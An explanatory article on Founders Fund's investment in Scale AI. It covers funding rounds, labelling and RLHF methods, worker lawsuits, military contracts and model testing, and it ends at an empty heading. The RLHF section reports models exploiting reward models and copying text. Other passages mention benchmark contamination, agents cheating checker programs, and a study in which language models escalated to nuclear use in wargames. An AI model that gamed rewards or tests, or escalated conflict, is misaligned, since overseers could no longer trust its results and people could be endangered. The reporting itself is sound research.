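# Founders Fund's investment in Scale AI

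## How Founders Fund came to back Scale AI

Founders Fund, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, led a $100 million investment in Scale AI in August 2019 that valued the three-year-old company at more than $1 billion. Scale, also in San Francisco, sells labelled data. It has people, helped by software, mark up raw images, text and other material so that AI models can learn from it. Scale later supplied training data to leading AI developers, sold AI systems to the US military and built tests of AI models. In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The Information expected the deal to bring "big paydays" to Founders Fund and other early investors.

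### The firm and the company

Peter Thiel, Ken Howery and Luke Nosek, who had worked together at the payments company PayPal, started Founders Fund in 2005. They promised never to remove entrepreneurs from their own companies. Gabriele (2025), in *No Rivals*, a history of the firm, describes the promise as a direct challenge to older, activist venture investors, who helped run companies and might push founders out. Early stakes in Facebook and in Palantir, a data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded, established the firm's reputation. Its best investment came later, in the rocket company SpaceX, a stake worth $18.2 billion by mid-2025.

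Scale began in 2016, when Wang was 19 and had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Contrary Research, he and his co-founder Lucy Guo met while working at Quora, the question-and-answer site. They joined Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches very young companies, and raised $120,000. They considered several kinds of AI infrastructure before choosing to focus on self-driving cars, whose developers had enormous amounts of camera footage and needed people to label it. Guo left Scale in 2018, before Founders Fund invested. She had once applied for the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to leave university and build a business, but nothing on record connects the fellowship with the deal.

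Other venture firms invested in Scale before Founders Fund did. Accel backed the company in 2017. Levine (2018), the Accel partner on the deal, recalls in *The Next Step of AI* that Scale's first San Francisco office was in his basement. By August 2018, when Index Ventures led the next round, Scale had labelled driving data covering more than 200,000 miles. Its customers included Lyft, Nuro, Zoox and General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise.

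### How a venture round works

In a venture round, a start-up creates new shares and sells them to investors. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company and usually invests the most. The other investors buy on those terms. Rounds after the first small one are usually named by letter, and Scale's 2019 round was its Series C.

The parties set the price by agreeing on a valuation. The pre-money valuation is what the company is worth before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation includes that cash. Dividing the sum invested by the post-money valuation gives the new investors' share of the company, so $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion buys 10%. Scale gave its 2019 valuation only as "over $1B" and didn't say whether that was pre-money or post-money. Either way, the investors in that round together bought at most 10% of the company.

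Every later round creates more shares, and an investor who buys none of them ends up with a smaller percentage. This is dilution. Suppose that someone held 5% of Scale just before December 2020, when the company raised $155 million at a post-money valuation of about $3.5 billion. The new shares came to about 4.4% of the enlarged company, so the old 5% shrank to about 4.8%. That smaller slice was worth some $167 million, whereas 5% of a $1 billion company is worth $50 million. (Shares that a company issues to its staff dilute investors too, and this sum leaves them out.)

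### The August 2019 round

Scale announced the Series C on 5 August 2019. Accel, Coatue Management, Index Ventures, Spark Capital and Thrive Capital invested alongside Founders Fund (The Robot Report, *Scale AI raises $100M Series C for annotation services to train AI*, 2019). Instagram's founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, also invested, as did Adam D'Angelo of Quora, where Wang and Guo had worked.

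Founders Fund shared Scale's $100 million round with at least eight other investors, though some accounts of Scale's history attribute the full amount to Founders Fund. The only published figure for the firm's own investment comes from The Information, which reported before the deal closed that Founders Fund was expected to put in around $50 million. The Information's source was a single unnamed person, and a spokeswoman for the firm declined to comment on "rumors and speculation". Half of the round would be an unsurprising amount for a lead investor, but no later source confirms it.

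The Information, citing the data provider PitchBook, put Scale's valuation in the 2018 round at $90 million, so the valuation rose about elevenfold in a year. Revenue rose nearly as fast. One of The Information's sources said that annual recurring revenue, meaning what customers had committed to spend over the next 12 months, had grown from $4 million to $40 million. If those numbers are right, investors paid about 22 times recurring revenue in 2018 and about 25 times in 2019, so the higher valuation came mostly from revenue growth and only slightly from a higher multiple. The lower revenue figure, at least, fits with Index Ventures' announcement of August 2018, in which the firm cited "multiple millions of dollars in revenue".

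Wang said in Business Insider India's *Meet the 22-year old founder* (2019) that the company, which had about 100 staff, was "close to break even or even profitable". Another 30,000 or so contract workers finished the labels that Scale's software had begun, three times the number Levine had given a year earlier.

Developers of self-driving cars still dominated Scale AI's customer list, which included Waymo, Cruise, Uber, Lyft, Nuro, nuTonomy and the Toyota Research Institute. The company also named Airbnb and OpenAI in its announcement, and described work on satellite and drone maps, warehouse robots, online search and shops without cashiers.

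In that announcement Wang also explained why he thought labelled data was the critical bottleneck in AI. Programmers improve ordinary software by writing more or better code, but a machine-learning system improves when it gets more data, and in most cases, Wang argued, somebody has to label that data before there can be a model. He traced the field's modern period to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's laboratory launched in 2009. Labelling was slow, manual and expensive, and by his estimate reaching human-level performance took billions or tens of billions of examples, which only a handful of giant companies could pay for. A supplier that labelled data for everyone would open the field to the rest. Wang's model was Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to companies that would otherwise have to build their own.

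Wang had a commercial interest in this argument, since Scale sold labels. The argument fit computer vision well in 2019 but fit language less well. OpenAI's GPT-2, released that February, had learned mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled web pages. Scale still helped OpenAI train GPT-2 in 2019, according to *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation* (Goldman, 2024). Wang's claim later became more modest. In 2019 he wrote that an AI system's performance depends more on the data than on the algorithm, but by 2024 he was telling Goldman that data is one of three things AI depends on, alongside algorithms and computing power.

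### Who handled the investment

Three people at Founders Fund have a documented connection with Scale. One is Napoleon Ta, a partner who focuses on growth investing (buying into companies that already have substantial sales). An old biography, The Org's *Napoleon Ta*, describes him as an observer at "Scale Labs", which must mean the company itself because Scale's research group took that name only in 2026. It lists this role separately from the full board seats he then held at RigUp, The Athletic and Zenreach. The role would have let Founders Fund attend Scale's board meetings and speak at them, but not vote. How long Ta held it is unclear. A later biography, Founders Fund's *Napoleon Ta*, lists his board seats as Cognition, Persona and Rippling.

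The other two are Matias Van Thienen and John Luttig. Van Thienen joined in 2018 to work mainly on growth-stage and international deals, and according to Founders Fund's *Matias Van Thienen*, he "played a role" in the Scale investment. Founders Fund's *John Luttig* lists Scale among the investments he has worked on. Neither page describes the work or specifies whether it concerned the 2019 round or the later ones that the firm joined.

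Thiel's role in the investment can only be inferred. Press reports tend to call Founders Fund "Peter Thiel's venture firm", but he did not decide on deals alone, according to Axios' *Peter Thiel's Founders Fund isn't really Peter Thiel's Founders Fund* (2020). Any deal above $10 million needed the support of two partners and all three general partners, who were then Thiel, Keith Rabois and Brian Singerman. Each general partner could veto a deal and had to meet or at least speak with the founders first. Axios described these rules in February 2020, six months after the Scale round, and the firm's chief operating officer said that it reviewed its process regularly and sometimes made small changes. If much the same rules applied in August 2019, Thiel, Rabois and Singerman all spoke with Wang and approved the investment.

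Founders Fund's reasons for approving the investment are not known. The firm appears to have said nothing about them publicly at the time, and its staff pages list Scale without comment. Scale's other backers said more about their reasons. Levine wrote in 2018 that AI could be the next great trend in technology after software, and praised Scale's team. Mike Volpi of Index Ventures liked that Scale could do well from self-driving cars "regardless of which players ultimately come out on top". In 2025 Index Ventures' *Powering the Future of AI Safely and Ambitiously* added that the tip about Scale came from Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who relied on Scale to label his data. Founders Fund may have had similar reasons, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Its promise about founders may also have appealed to Wang, who told Business Insider India that "the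 best companies in the world are led by their founders", but he did not give this as his reason for choosing the firm.

### The move into later-stage investing

The deal came as Founders Fund was preparing to put much larger sums into older companies. Gabriele reports that Thiel had already predicted in 2010 that start-ups would stay private for longer, so more of their gain in value would go to private investors before a public offering. In February 2020 the firm raised its first fund solely for growth-stage companies. Axios put it at $1.5 billion, alongside a $1.2 billion flagship fund, excluding the partners' own money. The growth fund was to write cheques of at least $100 million and invest only where the firm expected to triple its money.

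Scale only partly fits this shift. The company was already earning tens of millions of dollars a year, and Ta and Van Thienen were both growth investors. But the round closed six months before the firm announced the growth fund, so the money probably came from one of its general funds, and a cheque of about $50 million would have been half the new fund's minimum. Growth funds have since become the larger part of the firm's fundraising. Bloomberg's *Founders Fund Raises $5 Billion for Early- to Late-Stage Deals* reported a $3.4 billion growth fund in 2022. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reported a fourth growth fund of $6 billion, of which $1.5 billion came from the firm's management and employees.

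### Scale's funding rounds, 2016 to 2024

| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead | Founders Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Seed | $120,000 | Not found | Y Combinator | Not listed |
| May 2017 | Series A | $4.5 million | Not found | Accel, Y Combinator | Not listed |
| August 2018 | Series B | $18 million | About $90 million | Index Ventures | Not listed |
| August 2019 | Series C | $100 million | Over $1 billion | Founders Fund | Led |
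| December 2020 | Series D | $155 million | Over $3.5 billion | Tiger Global | Not listed |
| April 2021 | Series E | $325 million | $7.3 billion | Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Tiger Global | Joined |
| May 2024 | Series F | $1 billion | $13.8 billion | Accel | Joined |

Scale AI itself put its December 2020 post-money valuation at "north of $3.5B". The Information had earlier reported an offer from Tiger Global, a New York investment firm, at $3.2 billion pre-money. Adding $155 million to that gives less than $3.4 billion, so the final price was somewhat better for Scale than the reported offer. Scale named only Tiger Global as an investor when it announced the round. Employbl, a jobs site with a database of start-ups, lists Tiger Global and one individual, but not Founders Fund. Founders Fund may not have invested in this round, but these short lists of investors are not enough to be sure.

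Founders Fund invested again four months later. *Data-labeling company Scale AI valued at $7.3 billion with new funding* (Kahn, 2021) lists it among the existing investors that took part in the Series E. By then, Scale expected $100 million in revenue over 12 months. *Scale AI Raises $1 Billion Series F* (Intel Capital, 2024) also lists Founders Fund among the returning investors. The amount it invested in each of these rounds is not public.

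The 2024 round included both new and existing shares. Part of the $1 billion therefore went to selling shareholders rather than to Scale, and the round diluted Scale's owners less than the total suggests. Meta was among the new investors. By then, the company was very different from the one Founders Fund had bought into. Goldman reports that spending on generative AI drove 90% of Scale's business.

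## How Scale produces training data, from street images to human feedback

In 2019 Scale's workers mostly marked up pictures of streets for developers of self-driving cars. By 2024 many of them were writing answers for chatbots to imitate or judging answers from chatbots.

### One street image

A developer of self-driving cars might have a photograph of a junction and need to know where every car, cyclist and pedestrian is. Its engineers send Scale the photograph and instructions on what to mark through an API, which lets one company's software make requests of another's. Machine learning and people then label the photograph together, as Scale AI described the service in 2019. Software can draw a first set of boxes around the objects it recognises, and a worker then corrects them by tightening a loose box, adding a cyclist half hidden behind a van, or deleting a "pedestrian" that is really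 a face on a poster. Scale returns the labels as data, for example a category and four coordinates for each box, and the developer trains its own model to produce those boxes from the photograph alone.

The instructions must first specify how to handle many small cases, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist and whether the box around a half-hidden car should include the hidden half. If two careful workers decide such cases differently, the model learns from contradictory labels.

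A common way to check a worker's box is to compare it with a trusted one. The score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). If the trusted box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the worker draws the same box 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 18,000 pixels and together cover 22,000, so the score is about 0.82.

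Checking every label this way would mean doing the work twice, so it makes sense to test workers on a sample. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Scale did this on a text project for OpenAI. A few trusted labellers first labelled examples, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed. It mixed these examples into the work of a larger group of freelancers, kept a running estimate of how well each person did on them, and removed those who did badly. At first the freelancers couldn't tell the tests from the real tasks, but that changed as OpenAI's model learned and its new answers stopped resembling the old ones in the tests. The method also makes labels more expensive, since people spend time on test questions that no customer will train on.

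### How human feedback trains a language model

Unlike a street image, which has more or less one right answer, a request for a polite letter to a landlord has thousands of acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a model towards answers that people rate more highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this in three stages.

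First, workers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Scale AI sells this kind of material as "instruction data" and says it takes a long time to build because annotators have to write well and sometimes need to know the subject.

Next, the model produced several answers to the same prompt and a worker ranked them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Ranking also avoids the inconsistency of marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues found that two good labellers often used the scale differently, and that their standards drifted as the model changed. Each worker on the 2022 project ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

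These pairs are preference data, and they train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The symbol σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected answer 1. The sigmoid turns the difference of 1 into 0.73, which is in effect the probability the model gave to the worker's choice, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1, the probability 27% and the loss 1.31. Training shifts the scores to lower the loss, and it pushes about 2.7 times as hard in the second case as in the first. The loss depends only on the difference between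 the scores, so 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1.

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Workers take no part in this stage, so a fairly small amount of human judgement can guide the scoring of many answers. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the follow-up to the 2019 experiment, the language model wrote a million summaries and the reward model scored them.

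The reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model trained hard enough against it will find terrible answers that score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the model strays from its starting point. In the 2019 version the penalty is β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability), where the developers choose β. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 from its score. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a test where software stood in for the labellers and rewarded cheerful text, the model produced strings like "Love this ride instantly tightly".

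### What Scale's labellers did for OpenAI

In the 2019 experiment, Scale's labellers helped to train GPT-2 further. OpenAI sent Scale a piece of text with four possible continuations, and Scale sent back the one a worker had picked. This worked very well for simple goals. After 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

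Summaries went less well. OpenAI collected 60,000 choices about summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, but the resulting model mostly copied. About 98% of the sentences in its news summaries, and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries, came straight from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of the news cases and 96% of the Reddit ones. For both news and Reddit, they liked the first three sentences of the source text even more than the model's summaries.

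Labellers preferred copied sentences partly because OpenAI had told them to penalise false statements but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is rarely false. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. But accuracy can't explain why labellers preferred copies to the human summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better overall. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) gives another reason. Labellers wanted to work fast, and it is quicker to check whether a sentence appears in an article than to judge a summary. Their choices trained the reward model to favour copying, which in turn trained the language model to copy.

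Scale's checks missed this, though OpenAI's set-up made them harder to run. OpenAI wanted to retrain its model as the labels came in, so Scale had to change its usual quality system to return them within about half an hour. By the time Scale spotted a poor worker, some of that person's choices might already have been used in training. The task was also hard to agree on. Choosing among four options, the researchers matched each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and matched Scale's labellers between 38% and 46% of the time (the paper's text and appendix give slightly different figures).

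By 2022 OpenAI was working more closely with a smaller group of contractors. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Scale and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The paper gives only the combined number, so Scale's share of the work is unclear.

The resulting models, InstructGPT, were strong evidence that human feedback was worth paying for. Labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used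 to train GPT-3. OpenAI used the same general method for ChatGPT later that year, again with Scale's help.

The labellers' habits and OpenAI's instructions also shaped the model. OpenAI had asked labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged on easy questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that the result depended on too many factors to predict. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. When several did, they agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow the preferences of this particular group, and of the researchers who instructed it, rather than "human values" in general.

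### Newer customers and harder tasks

In August 2023 OpenAI made Scale its preferred partner for companies that wanted to adapt GPT-3.5 for their own use. Microsoft and Meta have also been customers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing a Reuters report, lists Meta, OpenAI and Google as clients of Outlier, Scale's platform for language work. Some customers left after Meta bought its stake in June 2025, so the list may be partly out of date.

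The work has become harder. Once chatbots could write fluent answers about tax law or organic chemistry, an ordinary rater could no longer tell which of two answers was right. So Outlier recruits people with advanced degrees, professional experience or native command of a language to write difficult problems, correct a model's reasoning and list what a good answer must contain. Collecting good preference data can cost a customer hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

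By 2026 AI developers were also buying training environments for agents, models that carry out tasks using software. An environment might consist of a working copy of an online shop, a request to refund a customer, and a program that checks whether the refund went through. The program's result determines the reward, so people don't have to compare answers, but they still have to invent the task and write a checking program that the model can't cheat. Scale also sells environments, but the share of its revenue that comes from them is not public.

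### Borrowed accounts and machine-written answers

Expert work pays better than drawing boxes, which gives people a reason to pose as experts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European worker accounts. One advertisement promised more than $1,000 a week and showed a screenshot from an Outlier account. A customer that pays for a native German speaker may therefore get someone else, and Scale's records of the worker's earlier test results would be for the wrong person.

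Chatbots create a similar problem, since a worker can paste in a machine's answer and collect the fee. In 2025 the magazine Inc. reported, citing internal documents, that spam had plagued a Scale project for Google in 2023 and 2024, including gibberish and text generated by ChatGPT. Scale disputed the story and said its safeguards caught spam before it reached customers. If Scale is right, it bore the cost of finding and discarding the bad work. Any ChatGPT text that reached Google would have trained its model to imitate a competitor's, including the competitor's mistakes.

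### Working conditions on Remotasks and Outlier

Scale set up Remotasks in 2017, mainly to label images and driving data, and built much of its workforce in Southeast Asia and Africa. In 2022 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that the platform met only one of ten minimum standards for fair work, which cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation.

The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Remotasks often paid workers in the Philippines late and gave some only a few per cent of what it had promised them. Many of the workers were freelancers whom labour law did not protect. Pay for some tasks fell below one cent after the platform expanded into India and Venezuela, where more people competed for the same jobs. Scale told the newspaper that late or interrupted payments were extremely rare and that it was continually improving its pay system.

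Remotasks pulled out of several countries in early 2024, including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Scale gave administrative and operational reasons. Critics had already complained that workers could lose access abruptly, and that Remotasks obscured its connection with Scale.

Outlier offered better rates on paper. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), former worker Steve McKinney alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused payment when a task ran past its time limit. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries said they were mostly unpaid for training and meetings. Counting those hours, one in Portugal estimated real pay at around $4 an hour and one in the United States at less than $5. These individual estimates don't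 establish what a typical Outlier worker earns.

McKinney sued in San Francisco in December 2024, naming Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and executives including Wang. His case depended on whether Scale had wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. The second would have been hard for Scale to prove, because its usual business is labelling data.

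In January 2025 a second worker sued over similar wage claims, and a group of contractors sued, alleging psychological harm from tasks involving violence and abuse. On 9 May 2025 Chloe Agape, a former employee in New York, filed another wage suit against Scale and HireArt. The same day, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale begun under President Biden, Gazetteer SF reported.

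Scale disputed McKinney's claims and denied liability, but agreed to pay $12.5 million, about 1.4% of its 2024 revenue of $870 million, to settle the wage case before trial. As a result, no judge decided whether Scale's labellers are employees. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, so workers in Manila or Lisbon get nothing from it. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post by a law firm that represents workers, says that the court has given preliminary approval. It does not report final approval or an outcome for the psychological-harm suit.

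In the newest dispute, noyb, a European privacy group, filed five complaints against Scale on 27 October 2026 in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over its alleged surveillance of Outlier workers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) puts the number of these workers at 900,000, thirty times Scale's contract workforce in 2019. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny, DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the recordings could be turned back into a video of a whole work session. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook also allegedly ran during the work.

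Workers also have to send identity documents and video of their faces to Persona, an identity-checking company whose board includes Napoleon Ta of Founders Fund. Noyb considers these checks invasive and says Outlier repeats them without explanation. Noyb has asked regulators to fine Scale.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It says it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports. Consent is a weak defence if refusing means losing the work, because European law requires consent to be freely given. No regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November 2026, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

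## Scale's military contracts and its tests of AI models

Scale's first large military contract was for data labelling, which it also sold to developers of self-driving cars. In September 2020 the US Army awarded it $90.9 million to work out how to produce good labelled datasets for military AI. Scale later moved into chatbots and planning software, and won contracts to test AI models.

### What Scale sells to the military

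Labelling is still part of Scale's business. Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, describes a centre in St. Louis where workers label ordinary photographs, infrared images and radar images. Radar works at night and through cloud, but its images look so unlike photographs that labellers need special training. The labels are used to train models that guide drones or point out possible targets to a person.

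Scale launched Donovan in May 2023 to help users such as intelligence analysts get through large collections of reports. They ask a question, and a language model drafts an answer from the reports. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was an early user. In a statement to the Senate, Wang called Donovan the first large language model on a classified US government network.

In November 2024 Scale added Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had trained further on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. Scale's advertising showed the model recommending bombs for destroying a concrete building while limiting other damage. Weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. Scale replied that the example was meant only to illustrate that a customised model could respond to military questions, not to show what the product could do.

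Thunderforge, a prototype system for planning military operations, is more ambitious. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale to lead the project in March 2025. Planners now spend hundreds of hours gathering data on troops, roads, ports and supplies from incompatible computer systems, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Thunderforge is supposed to summarise that data, draft plans, test them in automated wargames and compare their risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025).

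Thunderforge uses several AI agents. One might examine supply routes while another looks for weaknesses at sea, and the software combines their work for a human planner. Microsoft supplies language models. Anduril, a weapons and defence software company, is building Scale's models into Lattice, its modelling and simulation software, according to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025).

Thunderforge's first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported in May that the Indo-Pacific command would use the system in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. An IEEE Spectrum article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, confirms a test in June but gives no results. Both commands were still testing the system in January 2026.

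### Contract ceilings and money spent

Announcements of military contracts usually give the ceiling, which is the most the government may spend. The money it has legally committed, called obligations, can be far lower. For example, the U.S. Army described the $20 billion figure for another company's contract as "the maximum potential value, not an obligated amount".

By the time Scale's 2020 contract ended in 2024, the Army had committed $105.6 million of a possible $110.2 million, according to *W911QX20C0051*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts.

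Scale AI's January 2022 agreement with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) only allowed it to compete for orders to test AI systems. Scale announced a "$249 million-ceiling" agreement, which press reports rounded to $250 million. The JAIC gave such agreements to 79 suppliers. One of them, DataRobot (2022), announced the same $249 million ceiling, so the suppliers almost certainly shared it. By April 2025 Scale's agreement had produced no orders, according to HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*.

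| Date | Customer and purpose | Ceiling or announced value | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Army Research Laboratory: labelled datasets | $110.2 million | $105.6 million |
| January 2022 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center: testing | $249 million, apparently shared | None by April 2025 |
| February 2024 | Pentagon's AI office: tests for language models | Not found | Not found |
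| March 2025 | Defense Innovation Unit: Thunderforge | Undisclosed | Not found |
| August 2025 | Army Research Laboratory: AI research | $99.5 million | $2.3 million by September 2025 |
| September 2025 | Pentagon's AI office: access to Scale's products | $100 million, raised to $500 million in May 2026 | Not found |
| February 2026 | Air Force Research Laboratory: AI agents | $32.2 million | Not found |

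The ceilings in the table add up to about $991 million and the known commitments to about $108 million. Total commitments must be higher, because the largest deal is among those with no spending figure.

That deal, from September 2025, lets any part of the Pentagon order from Scale at prices agreed in advance. The Pentagon's central AI office pays some of the cost, and Scale doesn't have to compete for each project. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's government business, said the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the original $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) notes that the increase came only eight months after the award. Army, Navy and Marine Corps units have all placed orders. These orders are good evidence of demand, but they don't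 show how much of the new $500 million the Pentagon will spend.

Scale was the only bidder for its 2020 award from the Army Research Laboratory. Its August 2025 contract with the laboratory drew 11 bids, according to HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011*. BidsFactory's *SCALE AI, INC*, which collects federal notices, lists the Air Force's February 2026 award to Scale. The award pays for AI agents for the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, a planned aircraft from which leaders could command US forces during a nuclear war.

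Scale also bid unsuccessfully for a labelling contract bigger than any it is known to have won. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, awarded the contract to a smaller company, Enabled Intelligence, for up to $708 million over seven years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025).

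### Links with Thiel's circle

Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, co-founded Anduril in 2017, and Founders Fund invested in it. The firm therefore owned shares in two of the three companies named in the Thunderforge announcement.

Michael Kratsios has worked for Thiel, Scale and the government. He was Thiel's chief of staff and a principal at Thiel Capital, Thiel's private investment company, before he joined the first Trump administration in 2017. He became the government's chief technology officer, and from July 2020 he was also the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. Scale hired him in May 2021 as managing director and head of strategy. In March 2025 he returned to government as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

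No known source shows that Thiel, Stephens or Founders Fund influenced a contract for Scale, or that Kratsios took part in awarding Scale's 2020 Army contract. The timing of that award invites suspicion because Kratsios held the Pentagon research post at the time and Scale hired him eight months after it. However, the Army's own contracting command made the award after an open call for bids, which only Scale answered. The Pentagon asked for Thunderforge proposals in 2024, under President Biden, and Scale lost the $708 million contract while Kratsios was in the White House. Neither fact rules out influence elsewhere, but the case for it rests on personal connections.

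### The argument over AI in military planning

Wang argued for military AI before a House subcommittee in July 2023. According to Time, he said that the country that adopts new technology fastest and best wins wars, and that China understood this. He said that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools and called AI "China's Apollo project". The House Armed Services Committee's record of the hearing, *Man and Machine* (2023), includes his essay "The AI War and How to Win It".

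Scale kept making this argument after Wang left. Its *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says that a large war plan can take two years to write and may be out of date by the time it is approved. Small changes can take months. If software could test new options within hours, a commander surprised by an attack would have something better to work from than an outdated plan.

Faster planning is useful only if the plans are sound. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge for the Defense Innovation Unit, told IEEE Spectrum that language models sometimes produce false answers that sound completely confident. A model might produce a persuasive plan that sends a warship through the middle of Australia, which an officer would catch. A plan that overestimates how much fuel a port can handle would be much harder to spot, and checking every such assumption would use up some of the time the software had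 saved. Tangermann, in *Pentagon Signs Deal to “Deploy AI Agents for Military Use”*, likewise objected that the Pentagon was adopting AI agents before developers had dealt with their known faults.

Scale concedes much of this in its 2026 paper, which says that it can be hard to know why a language model is wrong and that standard measures of AI reliability "remain immature". Its answer is to combine language models with physics-based simulations, restrict what agents may do and test them heavily. These measures are sensible, but they fit poorly with the paper's claim that the Pentagon's main obstacle is now its culture rather than the technology.

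Critics also doubt that human oversight will work under pressure. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Stanford University, fears that commanders in a crisis will find it easier to accept an AI's suggestion than to challenge it, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. She co-wrote *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), in which five language models ran fictional countries in a simulated crisis. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and they made the decisions themselves, whereas Thunderforge is meant to advise people.

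Scale's idea of human oversight has loosened. In March 2025 it promised that Thunderforge's agents would work "always under human oversight". The 2026 paper proposes moving commanders from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they supervise and step in when needed. It adds that some military systems may have to run fully autonomously for long periods when an enemy jams communications. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that rule covers weapons, and software that drafts plans for officers to approve may not count as one.

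### How Scale came to test AI models

Scale founded its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in 2023 and published its first rankings of AI models in May 2024. The rankings covered coding, mathematics, Spanish and how well models follow instructions. Scale kept the questions private, because a model that has seen a test during training can score well without having the skill being tested. Its researchers had just measured this effect by writing about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems.

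Under a one-year agreement announced in February 2024, Scale was to write tests of language models for the Pentagon, based on military uses, and add them to its own testing platform. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, made Scale an outside evaluator. The two would develop tests together, and AI developers could choose whether to have Scale run them and whether to share the results with the institute.

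### Humanity's Last Exam

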